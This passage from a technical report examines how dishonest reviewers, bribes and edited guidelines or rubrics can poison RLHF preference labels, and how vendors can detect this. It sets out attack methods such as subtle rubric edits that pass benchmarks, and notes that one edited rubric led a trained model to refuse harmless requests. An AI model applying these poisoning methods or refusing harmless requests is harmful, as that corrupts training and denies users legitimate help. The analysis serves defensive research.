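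Fixing the reward model isn't enough. Four outside reward models that penalized the word still increased its use, because the answers containing it really were better. Three reward models designed to resist such problems also failed to solve this one. Two limited the bias to 59% and 67% of answers but improved quality much less, while the third improved quality more but let the bias reach 100%. Collecting new labels over five rounds reduced the bias, but quality was again lower. Hahm and colleagues' method for detecting the problem had a false positive rate of 56%.

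The researchers engineered the link between bias and quality, and it is not known whether the link arises in normal training. An attacker would need some way to create it, such as corrupting the data that taught the model to write answers, which a reviewer who only compares outputs can't do.

GPT-4.1's preference for the plainer answer suggests a partial remedy. If a developer suspects a bias, it can show reviewers pairs of answers that differ only in that bias, so that differences in quality don't obscure what reviewers think of it. This is an inference from the experiment, and the developer would have to know which bias to look for.

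### Altered guidelines

A dishonest edit to the guidelines can change every reviewer's labels, not just those of one dishonest reviewer. Honest reviewers split evenly on the two vacuum-cleaner answers discussed earlier. If someone adds a plausible clarification that persuades 40% of the reviewers to choose A every time, A's share rises to 70%, and with β = 0.1 the trained model writes A almost 4,800 times as often as B. Majority voting makes this worse, because A wins 78% of the time when three reviewers judge each comparison. Checks on the reviewers would find nothing, since nobody has taken a bribe or used someone else's account.

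Anyone could edit some of the public Scale AI project files that Ticong described. Business Insider reported in June 2025 that it had found dozens of public files, including material for Meta, Google and xAI. There was no sign of a breach and no report of anyone changing an instruction. Scale AI said it was investigating and had stopped users from sharing documents publicly from its systems.

An attacker who edited a rubric might get the change past a normal review. *Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on AI judges. Developers often approve a new rubric if the judge still agrees with human labels on a benchmark of standard comparisons. Ding and colleagues produced natural-sounding edits that passed this test but made the judge less accurate on a different set of comparisons. In the most extreme case, the judge's accuracy rose from 69% to 71% on the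 benchmark but fell from 83% to 55% on another set of safety comparisons. For helpfulness, the largest drop was 9.5 percentage points.

Reading the rubrics did not reveal the problem. In blind comparisons, both human and AI evaluators tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals. The edits mostly changed how the judge balanced legitimate aims. One edited rubric treated not engaging with a request as the safest choice, and a model trained on the resulting labels refused harmless requests.

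The damage carried over into training. Ding and colleagues used DPO to train one 8-billion-parameter model on labels from the edited rubrics and another on labels from the originals. An independent AI judge preferred the first model's answers in only 24–43% of comparisons, depending on the test. Some of the worst results were on the same type of question as the benchmark, on which the edited rubric had passed.

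Three common safeguards helped unevenly. The table gives the accuracy that the judge still lost on two of the test sets.

| Safeguard | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5 points | 27.9 points |
| Correctly judged examples for the judge | 9.0 | 25.3 |
| Majority vote of three AI judges | 5.8 | 25.7 |
| A second benchmark | 4.3 | 27.9 |

Human reviewers might resist such edits better than an AI judge does, since they can object to an instruction that produces absurd results. They might also be slower to apply a change consistently. The experiment didn't test either possibility. The attacker also had an unusual advantage, because the editing process used sample comparisons from the subject it was meant to corrupt. A vendor insider could get those easily, but a stranger who found an open document might not.

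### Clearer criteria and worked examples

The most direct repair is to make close calls clear, as in the vacuum-cleaner example. Each criterion should cover one thing, because graders often give full credit when an output meets only half of a two-part criterion. Guidelines should also penalise faults such as false statements, padding and unrequested promotion, and state which criterion takes priority when two conflict.

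*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* discusses grouping criteria so that an output earns credit only if it meets the whole group. In the cover-letter rubric, the developer could group the criterion on the unsupported claim with the two minor criteria that the better output met, making a group worth 9 points. The output that misses the claim would then score 6 out of 15 instead of 10, and the better one would still score 9. However, an output now loses 9 points if a grader misjudges one criterion in the group.

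Worked examples help most when they cover cases where two rules could conflict. Lily's guidelines call for warmth and discourage flattery, so a useful example would show a nervous applicant's letter and two replies, one that reassures him or her and then identifies two weak paragraphs, and one that only reassures. It would also include an explanation that the first is better because warmth doesn't replace criticism. A reviewer who picked the flattering reply in a similar case could then no longer claim to be following the guidelines.

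Under an ambiguous rule such as "minimize harm", one AI judge may count only physical injury while another includes damage to someone's reputation. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) borrowed two repairs from law. They rewrote ambiguous rules to reduce disagreement, as an agency issues regulations to clarify a statute, and they told the judges which method of interpretation to use. On 5,000 scenarios from real chatbot conversations, both repairs made the judges significantly more consistent. Consistent judges can still be wrong, though, since Ding and colleagues' edited rubrics could push several judges in the same wrong direction.

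### Ties and written reasons

Some labels don't reflect a real opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues cite sixty years of research in which people answered survey questions without holding a view, or formed one on the spot from incidental cues. A "cannot decide" option lets reviewers say they have no view instead of guessing.

The result depends on how the developer counts "cannot decide" answers. Suppose 10 of 100 reviewers always choose A. Of the 90 honest reviewers, 60 answer "cannot decide", 15 choose A and 15 choose B.

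| Treatment of "cannot decide" | Votes for A and B | Ratio in the trained model, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Discard those answers | 25 to 15 | About 165 to 1 |
| Count each as half a vote for A and half for B | 55 to 45 | 7.4 to 1 |
| Drop the comparison if most reviewers can't decide | None | No effect from this comparison |

When reviewers can answer "cannot decide", discarding only those answers makes the attack much stronger than it would be without the option, because the dishonest reviewers never use it. Dropping the whole comparison is safer, but it requires several reviewers per comparison. It also lets colluding reviewers remove labels they dislike by answering "cannot decide".

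Written reasons provide some of the information that a label alone leaves out. Buyl and colleagues call for datasets that document reviewers' judgment calls and the reasons for them. A biased reviewer can invent a good reason for any single choice, but keeping the reasons consistent across many choices is harder. If a reviewer praises one output for being brief and the next for being thorough, and always favours the same brand, a checker has grounds to investigate. An AI model can also write plausible reasons, so this check works better against careless bias than against a determined attacker.

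If each reason takes two minutes and reviewers earn $40 an hour, reasons for 100,000 comparisons would cost about $133,000. Asking for them on a random tenth would cost about $13,000. The request for a reason should appear only after the reviewer has chosen. Otherwise, a dishonest reviewer could choose honestly on those comparisons and cheat on the rest.

### Control over changes

Review guidelines should be protected like software code. Few people should be able to edit them, and someone outside the project should approve each change, because a bribed manager could otherwise approve their own. The system should keep every version, along with the name of the person who changed it and the reason. Clarifications in chat channels and training calls need the same controls. Otherwise an attacker can mislead reviewers by posting a helpful-looking answer to a question, without editing the official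 document.

The developer should also record which version of the guidelines the reviewer saw for each label. If 100 reviewers each complete 40 comparisons a day and a bad edit stays in place for two days, it affects 8,000 labels. With version records, the developer can set those labels aside and have reviewers judge the comparisons again. Without them, it may have to suspect the entire dataset.

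Approval takes time, and Lily's reviewers already complain about instructions that keep changing. Vendors could collect minor clarifications and release them once a week, with a faster route for urgent ones. Fewer releases would also make an unauthorised change easier to notice.

### Testing a draft for disagreement

Developers can find many ambiguities before reviewers start work. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), researchers had annotators try the guidelines on about 50 samples, answered their questions and added missing rules. In the main study, the five annotators all chose different labels on only about 1% of items, which the researchers took as evidence that the guidelines were clear. This is weak evidence, because a rule with two possible readings would split five people three to two, not five ways.

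*A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) measured the effect of revision more directly. Annotators looked for enthymemes, arguments that leave a premise unstated, and the researchers refined the guidelines between practice rounds. Agreement between annotators rose from 0.02 in the first round to 0.45 in the third, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The sharpest rise followed a rule that narrowed which content counted. Practice may explain some of the improvement. Clearer rules also did not stop one annotator from making more mistakes towards the end of each set, probably from tiredness or overload.

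AI models can do this kind of testing on a much larger scale. For *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values, such as doing what the user asks and giving sound business advice. They gave these requests to twelve models from four companies, then checked the answers from the five OpenAI models against OpenAI's *Model Spec*. All five broke the specification in 9.7% of the cases where their answers differed most, compared with 0.7% of the cases where their answers were similar.

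If five very different answers all break the rules, the rules may not allow any good answer. Zhang and colleagues read cases like this and found rules that contradicted each other. Some requests were risky but might have had a legitimate research purpose. Complying with them broke a safety rule, and refusing broke the rule to "assume best intentions".

The three AI judges that checked the answers agreed with one another only 68–77% of the time, and their disagreements also pointed to unclear rules. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted a chatbot's curriculum because everything in it was true, while another rejected it because leaving out established science was inaccurate. Adding a sentence on whether accuracy covers omissions would resolve this disagreement. AI models may find different passages unclear than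 human reviewers do, so this method can help locate possible problems but can't replace a trial with people.

The same kind of trial can catch a harmful edit before release. The vendor can give the old and new wording to separate groups of reviewers and compare their choices on the same subject. To detect a shift from 50% to 70% in how often reviewers choose one output, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 10% risk of missing the shift, each group would need about 120 judgments. At $8 per judgment, the test would cost about $1,900. Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% would take about 2,100 judgments per group and cost about $33,000. Ding and colleagues' results show that the comparisons must come from the subjects the reviewers will judge, because a test on other subjects can miss the damage.

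### When more detail does harm

Detailed rules also have drawbacks. The more exactly a rubric describes a good answer, the easier it is to write a bad answer that satisfies it, as the medical experiment showed. Buyl and colleagues note that making principles more specific can reduce conflicts between them but leave more comparisons that no principle covers. He and colleagues describe the same trade-off in law, where rigid rules are clear but adapt badly to new situations, and broad standards need institutions to constrain their interpretation.

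Gaming is the more manageable of these problems. A developer can regularly ask some reviewers for an overall judgment without the rubric, which is how Mahmoud and colleagues found that their model had got worse. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) also uses a second judgment. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family scores the same answers as the training judge, and a growing gap between their scores suggests gaming. Rubric dropout itself randomly leaves out some criteria at each step, so the model can't keep optimising for the same list. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, and developers could use both methods. Where a question has a checkable answer, they should check it as well. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites work in which combining such checks with rubric scores did better than using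 either alone.

Suppressing honest differences of opinion is harder to avoid. Developers have disagreed about how much to guide reviewers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* quotes Anthropic's 2022 explanation that it let workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit", whereas DeepMind asked its reviewers about specific rules, such as one against offering financial advice. Anthropic's approach captures more of what people think, but it also lets a biased reviewer pass off almost any rating as honest opinion.

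The choice can depend on where the disagreement comes from. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025), a paper on judging whether one sentence follows from another, separates disagreement caused by incomplete instructions from that caused by real ambiguity in the sentences. Better instructions can remove only the first kind without imposing an answer. A vendor can test for the first kind by clarifying the rule and asking reviewers again. If they now agree, the wording was probably the problem. If they still disagree, and their reasons reflect different values, another rule would only hide the disagreement.

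Leaving such a question open doesn't protect the minority view either, because training exaggerates a narrow majority, whether the extra votes came from an attacker or from honest reviewers. The developer should decide openly how the model should respond to these questions, for instance by presenting both views, and write that into the guidelines. Reviewers can then judge how well an output does this without voting on which view is right.

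## Monitoring agreement between reviewers

When several reviewers judge the same comparison, the vendor can measure how often they agree. This doesn't require knowing the right answer, so it can reveal problems on disputed subjects where gold questions are hard to write. But a reviewer who often disagrees with colleagues may be dishonest or careless, or may just have a different opinion, and dishonest reviewers who coordinate can agree with one another very often.

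### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Percentage agreement is the share of comparisons on which two reviewers chose the same output. Suppose two reviewers judge the same 100 comparisons:

| | Second reviewer chooses A | Second reviewer chooses B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer chooses A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First reviewer chooses B | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 55 | 45 | 100 |

The two reviewers agree on 75 of 100 comparisons, with both choosing A on 45 and both choosing B on 30, but some of that agreement is luck. The first reviewer chooses A 60% of the time and the second 55%. If they chose at those rates without reading anything, both would choose A on 33% of comparisons and both would choose B on 18%, so they would agree 51% of the time.

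Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. In the example, κ = (0.75 − 0.51) / (1 − 0.51), or 0.49. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Kappa can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the others. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026), pairs of annotators gave the same answer to a yes-or-no question 68–77% of the time, depending on the language, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two people, was only 0.09 to 0.28. Most annotators answered "yes" to about 80% of the items, so they would agree about 67% of the time by chance. Preference comparisons mostly avoid this problem if the platform shows the two outputs in random order, because A and B then win about equally often and chance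 agreement stays near 50%.

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is how often two judgments of the same item differ, and D_e is how often two judgments drawn at random from the whole dataset would differ. In the example these are 25% and 49%, so alpha is also 0.49. Alpha is more practical for large projects because it works with any number of reviewers and doesn't require each of them to judge every item. It can also count a disagreement between "slightly better" and "much better" as smaller than one over which output is better. A weighted form of Cohen's kappa does the same for pairs of reviewers.

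### How often reviewers agree

Reviewers have disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons since the early days of RLHF. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an OpenAI study, labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. The researchers agreed only 73% of the time, so lack of skill was probably not the main cause of disagreement. Their agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to 80% on the easiest, and reached about 95% when they discussed them first. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least did not help.

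The labelers who produced the training data for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A separate group, which OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed slightly more often, 77% of the time. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reported only about 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its crowdworkers.

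Recent figures are similar, even with better-qualified reviewers. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (Lv, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 16 experts with at least a master's degree compared 5,651 pairs of long research reports. Pairs of experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.43. The researchers deliberately made the comparisons hard by keeping only the two best reports for each question. Agreement varied by subject, with a kappa of 0.50 for law and 0.35 for the arts.

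Giving reviewers more options lowers agreement. The three annotators in *SocialArena* (2026) had four options and all chose the same one on 39% of items, which means any two of them agreed about 57% of the time. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators reached an alpha of 0.47 on 120 pairs of answers. In 63% of their disagreements, one person recorded a tie and the other a preference. When both picked a side, kappa averaged 0.68. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) could also record a tie, but they agreed almost 80% of the time, more than most.

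Some published datasets report far higher agreement because their creators removed the disagreements first. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a weighted kappa of 0.89 for more than 40,000 comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. They collected three to five annotations for each comparison, kept the three that agreed most, and dropped the comparison if even those differed widely. This selection raises agreement by itself. If five people each tossed a coin to choose between two outputs, at least three would always match, so keeping the three that agreed most would give perfect agreement.

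Unfiltered figures are much lower. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted kappas, calculated from individual annotations, of 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2, the predecessor of HelpSteer3. The HelpSteer2 figure comes from separate ratings of each output, so it isn't directly comparable with the 0.89. Still, a developer who buys labels should ask for the agreement figure from before filtering, because the filter may also have removed evidence of an attack.

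### Twenty reversed judgments

This natural disagreement makes an attacker's false labels harder to detect. If two honest reviewers agree 75% of the time and all comparisons are equally hard, each goes against the majority view on about 15% of comparisons. An honest reviewer who judges 1,000 comparisons then produces almost 150 labels that look wrong.

Suppose a reviewer who normally agrees with colleagues on 75% of comparisons is bribed to reverse their own judgment on the 20, out of 1,000, that concern one company. Without the bribe, they would have agreed with a colleague on 15 of those 20. Reversing every answer turns those 15 agreements into disagreements and the other 5 into agreements.

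| | Expected if honest | After the reversals | Normal variation (one standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 comparisons | 750 agreements (75%) | 740 (74%) | 14 (1.4 points) |
| The 20 about the company | 15 agreements (75%) | 5 (25%) | 1.9 (10 points) |

Overall agreement falls by less than one standard deviation, too little to notice, but agreement on the 20 comparisons falls by about five standard deviations. An honest reviewer would do that badly on 20 comparisons only about four times in a million.

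If honest reviewers agreed 99% of the time, the overall agreement rate would be enough to expose the fraud. The 20 reversals would raise the reviewer's disagreements from about 10 to about 30, an increase of more than six standard deviations. Guidelines that settle close calls therefore also make this monitoring more sensitive.

The vendor has to divide the work finely enough for the drop to show. If it files the 20 comparisons under a broader subject with 200, such as consumer products, the number of agreements falls from 150 to 140. That drop is 1.6 standard deviations, which honest reviewers often reach by chance.

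### False alarms from many tests

The vendor doesn't know in advance which reviewer or subject to check, so it has to test every reviewer on every subject. If 100 reviewers each judge 20 comparisons on each of 50 subjects, that is 5,000 tests, and some honest reviewers will do badly by chance. The next table shows how the result depends on the cut-off.

| Flag a reviewer who agrees on | Expected false flags in 5,000 tests | Chance of catching the 20 reversals |
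|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 or fewer | 69 | 99.6% |
| 8 of 20 or fewer | 5 | 96% |
| 6 of 20 or fewer | 0.15 | 79% |
| 5 of 20 or fewer | 0.02 | 62% |

The Bonferroni correction, a standard precaution, divides the acceptable risk of a false flag by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 5%, the vendor would have to use the strictest cut-off and would miss the saboteur more than a third of the time.

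Testing in two stages works better. The vendor can flag everyone who agrees on 8 or fewer, then give those reviewers 20 new comparisons on the same subject, mixed into their normal work. An honest reviewer who was unlucky the first time has about a 0.1% chance of failing again, while the saboteur fails both tests 92% of the time. At $8 per judgment, retesting six people costs $960. The second test removes nearly all false alarms due to luck, but an honest reviewer with an unusual opinion about the company will probably fail twice.

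The expected agreement must also come from the same subject. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas Lv and colleagues reported correspond to about 75% agreement on law and 67% on the arts. Applying the law cut-off of 8 to the arts would produce more than ten times as many false flags.

Tracking agreement by pair of reviewers can expose people who agree with each other too often, but it requires many shared comparisons. On a project where three of 100 reviewers judge each comparison and each person judges 1,000, any two reviewers share about 20. Two honest reviewers have a 0.3% chance of agreeing on all 20, so about 16 of the project's 4,950 pairs would do so by chance. If each pair shared 40 comparisons, even one such false alarm would be unlikely.

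On a project with 10,000 reviewers and random assignment, two reviewers share only 0.2 comparisons on average, so tracking agreement between pairs works only if the vendor gives suspected accounts the same work. Random assignment partly makes up for this, because colluding accounts on a project this large rarely get the same comparison.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Counting how often a reviewer agrees with colleagues treats every colleague as equally reliable. The Dawid–Skene model instead estimates the reviewers' error patterns and the true labels together. Dawid and Skene published it in 1979 to work out patients' true responses from recorded answers, according to *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019).

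The model describes each reviewer by a confusion matrix, a small table with the probability of each answer for each true label. For preference comparisons, it might show that a reviewer picks the first output 95% of the time when it is better, and 30% of the time when it is worse. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Take the majority vote on each comparison as a provisional label.
2. Compare each reviewer's answers with the provisional labels to estimate that reviewer's confusion matrix.
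3. Use the matrices to recalculate how likely each label is to be true, giving more weight to reviewers who make fewer errors.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the third step as a formula. In simplified notation, it is

P(true label is k) ∝ π_k × θ₁(k) × θ₂(k) × …

where π_k is how common label k is overall, and θ₁(k) is the probability that the first reviewer would give the answer they gave if k were true. Suppose one reviewer is right 90% of the time and chooses A, while two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If both labels are equally common, the odds in favour of A are (0.9/0.1) × (0.4/0.6)², or 4 to 1. The model gives A an 80% probability, although A lost the vote. In the next round, the first reviewer's answer counts as 0.8 of a correct answer and 0.2 of an error.

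A confusion matrix can also reveal a slant, but only if the labels record the feature the slant depends on. Labels coded as "first output" and "second output" can expose a reviewer who favours whichever output comes first. To expose one who favours a particular company, the vendor would have to code each label by whether the reviewer chose the output more favourable to that company.

The model in *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) explicitly assumes that reviewers behave the same way throughout and that their errors are independent. An attacker can violate either assumption. The reviewer with 20 reversals violates the first, and a good record on the other 980 comparisons gives that reviewer's false labels more weight than the labels of an honest but less accurate colleague.

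A later model called GLAD allows for difficulty by giving each reviewer an ability α and each item an easiness β:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αβ))

With an ability of 2, a reviewer is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% when β is 0.1. Unusual answers on hard comparisons therefore hardly affect the reviewer's estimated ability. This is fairer to honest reviewers, but it makes the model less likely to detect someone who cheats only on the hard ones.

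### Colluders can look like the best reviewers

Accounts that copy one another violate the assumption of independent errors. *Collusion Detection and Ground Truth Inference in Crowdsourcing for Labeling Tasks* (Song, Liu and Zhang, 2021) simulates ten workers who choose between two answers and are each right 70% of the time when they work alone. The following table, calculated from the paper's settings, gives a worker's average agreement with the other nine when three of the ten always submit the same answer as one another.

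| The three colluders' shared answer | Each colluder's agreement | Each honest worker's agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time | 67% | 58% |
| Right 50% of the time, a random guess | 61% | 55% |
| Right 30% of the time | 55% | 53% |

A vendor that rewarded agreement would rank the colluders first even when most of their answers were wrong. The Dawid–Skene model can fail in the same way. In the simulations, one common version tended to rate colluding workers as highly accurate.

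Song and colleagues therefore added a probability H, for each pair of workers, that the two give a coordinated answer instead of independent ones. Two independent workers who are each right 70% of the time match on 58% of tasks, so the chance of a match becomes

H + (1 − H) × 0.58

If a pair of workers matches on 79% of tasks, H is 0.5, meaning they appear to collude on half the tasks. The method penalises values of H above zero, so it reports collusion only when the evidence is fairly strong. When five of the ten workers always submitted the same random guess, majority voting recovered the right label about half the time, while the new method did so more than 80% of the time when there were enough tasks. It failed when five workers always agreed on the wrong answer, because its calculation starts from the assumption that most workers are right.

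On real data, the result depended heavily on the model of honest behaviour. In a set of bird photographs labelled by 39 people, the method flagged 446 of the 741 pairs when it assumed that everyone was equally accurate, 305 when it let accuracy vary from person to person, and none when it gave each person a full confusion matrix. The last version also produced the most accurate labels, so the flags from the simpler versions were probably false. A vendor that chose too simple a model could have accused most of its workforce.

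### A test on people who admitted colluding

*Detecting Non-Adversarial Collusion in Crowdsourcing* (KhudaBukhsh, Carbonell and Jansen, 2014) uses real ratings that 123 people gave to about 20 products for an e-commerce company. The dataset is rare because 36 of these people admitted to colluding, in about six groups of two to eleven. They wanted to be paid without doing the work, so one member of each group rated the products and the others submitted slightly altered copies.

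The detection method subtracts each product's average rating from each person's rating, so that two people don't look suspicious just for liking a popular product. It then measures how similar the results are for each pair of people and flags pairs above a fixed threshold. It found about 95% of the colluders, and about 86% of the people it flagged were colluders. Some of the others it flagged may have colluded without admitting it, but people with very similar tastes can also trigger the test.

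These figures imply that the method flagged about 7% of the honest raters, which was tolerable because almost a third of the group was colluding. If only 1% of reviewers colluded and the error rates stayed the same, just 12% of the flagged people would be colluders. More shared items help, since precision exceeded 99% in simulations with at least 25 items per person.

The vendor can limit a flagged group's influence without banning it. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues treated each group as a single rater with the group's average opinion. Collusion had shifted the typical product's average rating by more than 5%, and one product's by 18%. The correction reduced the typical shift to 0.7% and the largest to under 3%. For preference labels, the vendor could count a suspicious group as one vote while it investigates, which does little harm to honest reviewers if the suspicion is wrong.

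People who copy everything to save effort are easier to find than people who coordinate on one subject. KhudaBukhsh and colleagues note that a malicious group would typically rate most products near the average and give extreme ratings only to its targets. Their method would also work less well on questions with clear answers, where everyone who answers correctly looks like a colluder.

### One trusted reviewer

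A search for correlated groups can divide reviewers into two groups without showing which is honest. Vendors usually assume the larger group is honest, but this assumption fails if an attacker controls most of the accounts on a small project. Traganitis and Giannakis needed only one reviewer known to be honest to identify the honest group.

The method starts from a table of how often each pair of reviewers agrees. If honest reviewers follow the Dawid–Skene model, a few numbers per reviewer can explain all their agreement rates. The method groups reviewers whose rates fit such a pattern, then accepts the group that contains the trusted reviewer.

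In simulations with 60 reviewers, the attackers gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. The method detected them almost perfectly, and the version with a trusted reviewer kept working when attackers were the majority. The ordinary Dawid–Skene model quickly lost accuracy as the number of attackers grew. The method also did well on six real datasets with simulated attackers, though on some its accuracy fell when attackers were only 10% of the group.

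Attackers who behaved like ordinary, imperfect reviewers on the other items were harder to find. When they corrupted only a small share of the items, the method put everyone in one group and missed them. A reviewer who reverses 20 of 1,000 judgments corrupts 2% of them. Analyzing each subject separately would raise that share, but would leave each pair of reviewers with far fewer items in common.

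The vendor can combine such searches with other evidence. *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* describes a method that first groups workers with similar answers, then uses gold questions to find groups run by one person. Device and payment records could also help find these groups. The platform can also shuffle task numbers separately for each reviewer, as *Sequential Peer Prediction* suggests, so that reviewers can't coordinate through a rule like "choose the first output on even-numbered tasks".

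### Agreement from a shared chatbot

Reviewers who copy the same chatbot's answers can distort both majority votes and measures of agreement. In *TaP*, AI annotators agreed with one another on more than 90% of comparisons, well above the rate for humans. If many reviewers on a project copied such a model, average agreement would rise and the project would appear to be improving.

Comparing these reviewers with trusted experts may not expose them either. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) measured how well AI models and crowd workers matched human coders on tasks from 14 papers. The average alpha was 0.33 for the AI models and 0.20 for the crowd workers, so an honest crowd worker could fail a test that someone copying a chatbot would pass.

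Shared mistakes are better evidence of copying than shared correct answers. Suppose a popular chatbot disagrees with the experts on 100 of 1,000 comparisons, and honest reviewers side with the chatbot on 30 of those. A reviewer who copies the chatbot will side with it on almost all 100. To use this test, the vendor needs expert labels and a good guess about which chatbot reviewers are using. The experts must also work without AI, or their answers will contain the same mistakes.

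### A consistent slant on close calls

When honest reviewers split evenly, as in the vacuum-cleaner example, the vendor can't detect a reviewer who always favours one company by measuring agreement, and has to count how often each reviewer favours that company instead. An unbiased reviewer would favour it in all of 20 evenly split comparisons about one time in a million.

A weaker slant takes more data to detect. A reviewer who favours the company 70% of the time will do so in about 14 of 20 comparisons, but an unbiased reviewer has a 6% chance of favouring it at least that often. Over 100 comparisons, the expected 70 is four standard deviations above an even split. The vendor also needs to know which output favours the company, and an AI model could record this for every comparison. As with tests of agreement, testing many companies at once will produce false alarms.

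Even a certain slant doesn't prove dishonesty. The reviewer may simply like the company's products.

### Honest minorities

Most disagreement between reviewers seems to reflect taste or different readings of the request rather than mistakes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that reviewers preferred different outputs on 39% of the comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. In the samples of these disagreements they examined, length was the most common cause, contributing to 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Errors in the outputs, which some reviewers may have missed or taken less seriously, contributed to 14% and 24%.

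Some questions also have more than one good answer. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) note that one person may date Malaysia's independence to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, and another to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. They asked 20 Malaysians whether answers to 107 locally relevant prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three answers, judged by three people, and on 79% of prompts at least two answers had majority support. A system that keeps only the winning answer would treat the other acceptable answers as failures.

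That 79% is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had each accepted answers at random at that rate, two or more answers would have won majority support on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written explanations, which often gave coherent local or cultural reasons, are better evidence that their differences were real.

Monitoring agreement can drive such people out. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* began with six annotators and dropped the one who agreed least with the others (0.49, compared with 0.56 among the rest). Somebody always agrees least, so a vendor that regularly removes that person will gradually narrow the range of opinion. The vendor may not gain much reliability either, since Ghafouri and colleagues found that the typical annotator, not just a few bad ones, gave inconsistent answers to similar prompts.

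Whether a minority view counts as an error depends on why the developer asks for judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes three possible reasons. Under the extension model, reviewers apply the developer's standards on its behalf, so it makes sense to remove reviewers who depart from those standards. Under the evidence model, reviewers help establish which output is better, and a dissenter may have noticed something the others missed. Under the authority model, reviewers have a right to help decide how the AI behaves, and removing them for disagreeing would be like discarding votes. A developer might use the extension model for rules about dangerous requests and the authority model for questions of taste.

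One way to protect minority views is to keep disagreement in the data. But the ordinary reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested favoured one output about as strongly when reviewers disagreed as when they agreed, even after training on every individual label. The researchers then trained reward models that predict a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. These were better at telling divisive comparisons from agreed ones, scoring 0.16 higher on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A developer could use such a model to find divisive subjects that its guidelines should address.

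However, keeping every view also keeps the attacker's, because a bribed group that always favours one company looks like a minority with strong opinions. The vendor can check by recruiting 100 similar reviewers through another vendor. If 15% of the project's reviewers hold a view, about 15 of the new reviewers should share it. If only two do, the view probably doesn't come from the wider population, and the vendor should investigate the accounts of the reviewers who hold it. The test costs $800 if each new reviewer makes one comparison. It can't detect a bribed reviewer whose false judgments match an opinion that many honest people hold.

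## Training on partly corrupted labels and removing them afterwards

No combination of checks catches every dishonest reviewer, so some corrupted labels will reach training. Developers can limit the damage with training methods designed for data with some wrong labels. If they later identify the reviewer responsible and have kept the right records, they can withdraw that reviewer's labels and repair the model.

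### A correction for each label

R3M, which Bukharin and colleagues published in 2024, adds a correction δ to the Bradley–Terry formula for every comparison:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_chosen − r_rejected + δ)))

A large δ accounts for a label that the scores don't predict, so the reward model has less need to change its scores to fit that label. If corrections were free, every label could have one and the reward model would learn nothing. R3M therefore charges a penalty of λ times the size of each correction, which keeps most of them at zero. For given scores, the best correction is

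δ = max(log(1/λ − 1) − (r_chosen − r_rejected), 0)

When λ = 0.5, the correction δ is zero whenever the reward model's ranking matches the label. If the reward model scores A three points above B but a reviewer chose B, δ is 3. This reduces the relative size of the label's adjustment to the scores from about 0.95 to 0.5, so R3M weakens a surprising label but doesn't reverse it.

Bukharin and colleagues tested a DPO version of R3M on two public datasets without flipping any labels themselves. An AI judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's in 64% of dialogue tests, compared with 60% for ordinary DPO. For summaries, the figures were 62% and 58%. R3M corrected 1.2% of the dialogue labels and 10.8% of the summary labels. Discarding suspect comparisons worked about as well as R3M on summaries but did worse than ordinary DPO on dialogue, at 55%.

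In a simplified setting, they also proved that R3M recovers the true scores as the dataset grows, but only if the number of corrupted labels grows more slowly than the dataset. This condition would hold if 100 labels were corrupted in a dataset of 10,000 and 1,000 in a dataset of a million. It doesn't hold if an attacker controls a fixed share of the reviewers, and therefore of the labels.

R3M also failed in practice when many of the clear comparisons were corrupted. When Bukharin and colleagues flipped roughly the clearest quarter of comparisons, simulated robots achieved 16–26% of their normal performance with R3M and 8–21% without it.

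### Correcting for an assumed flip rate

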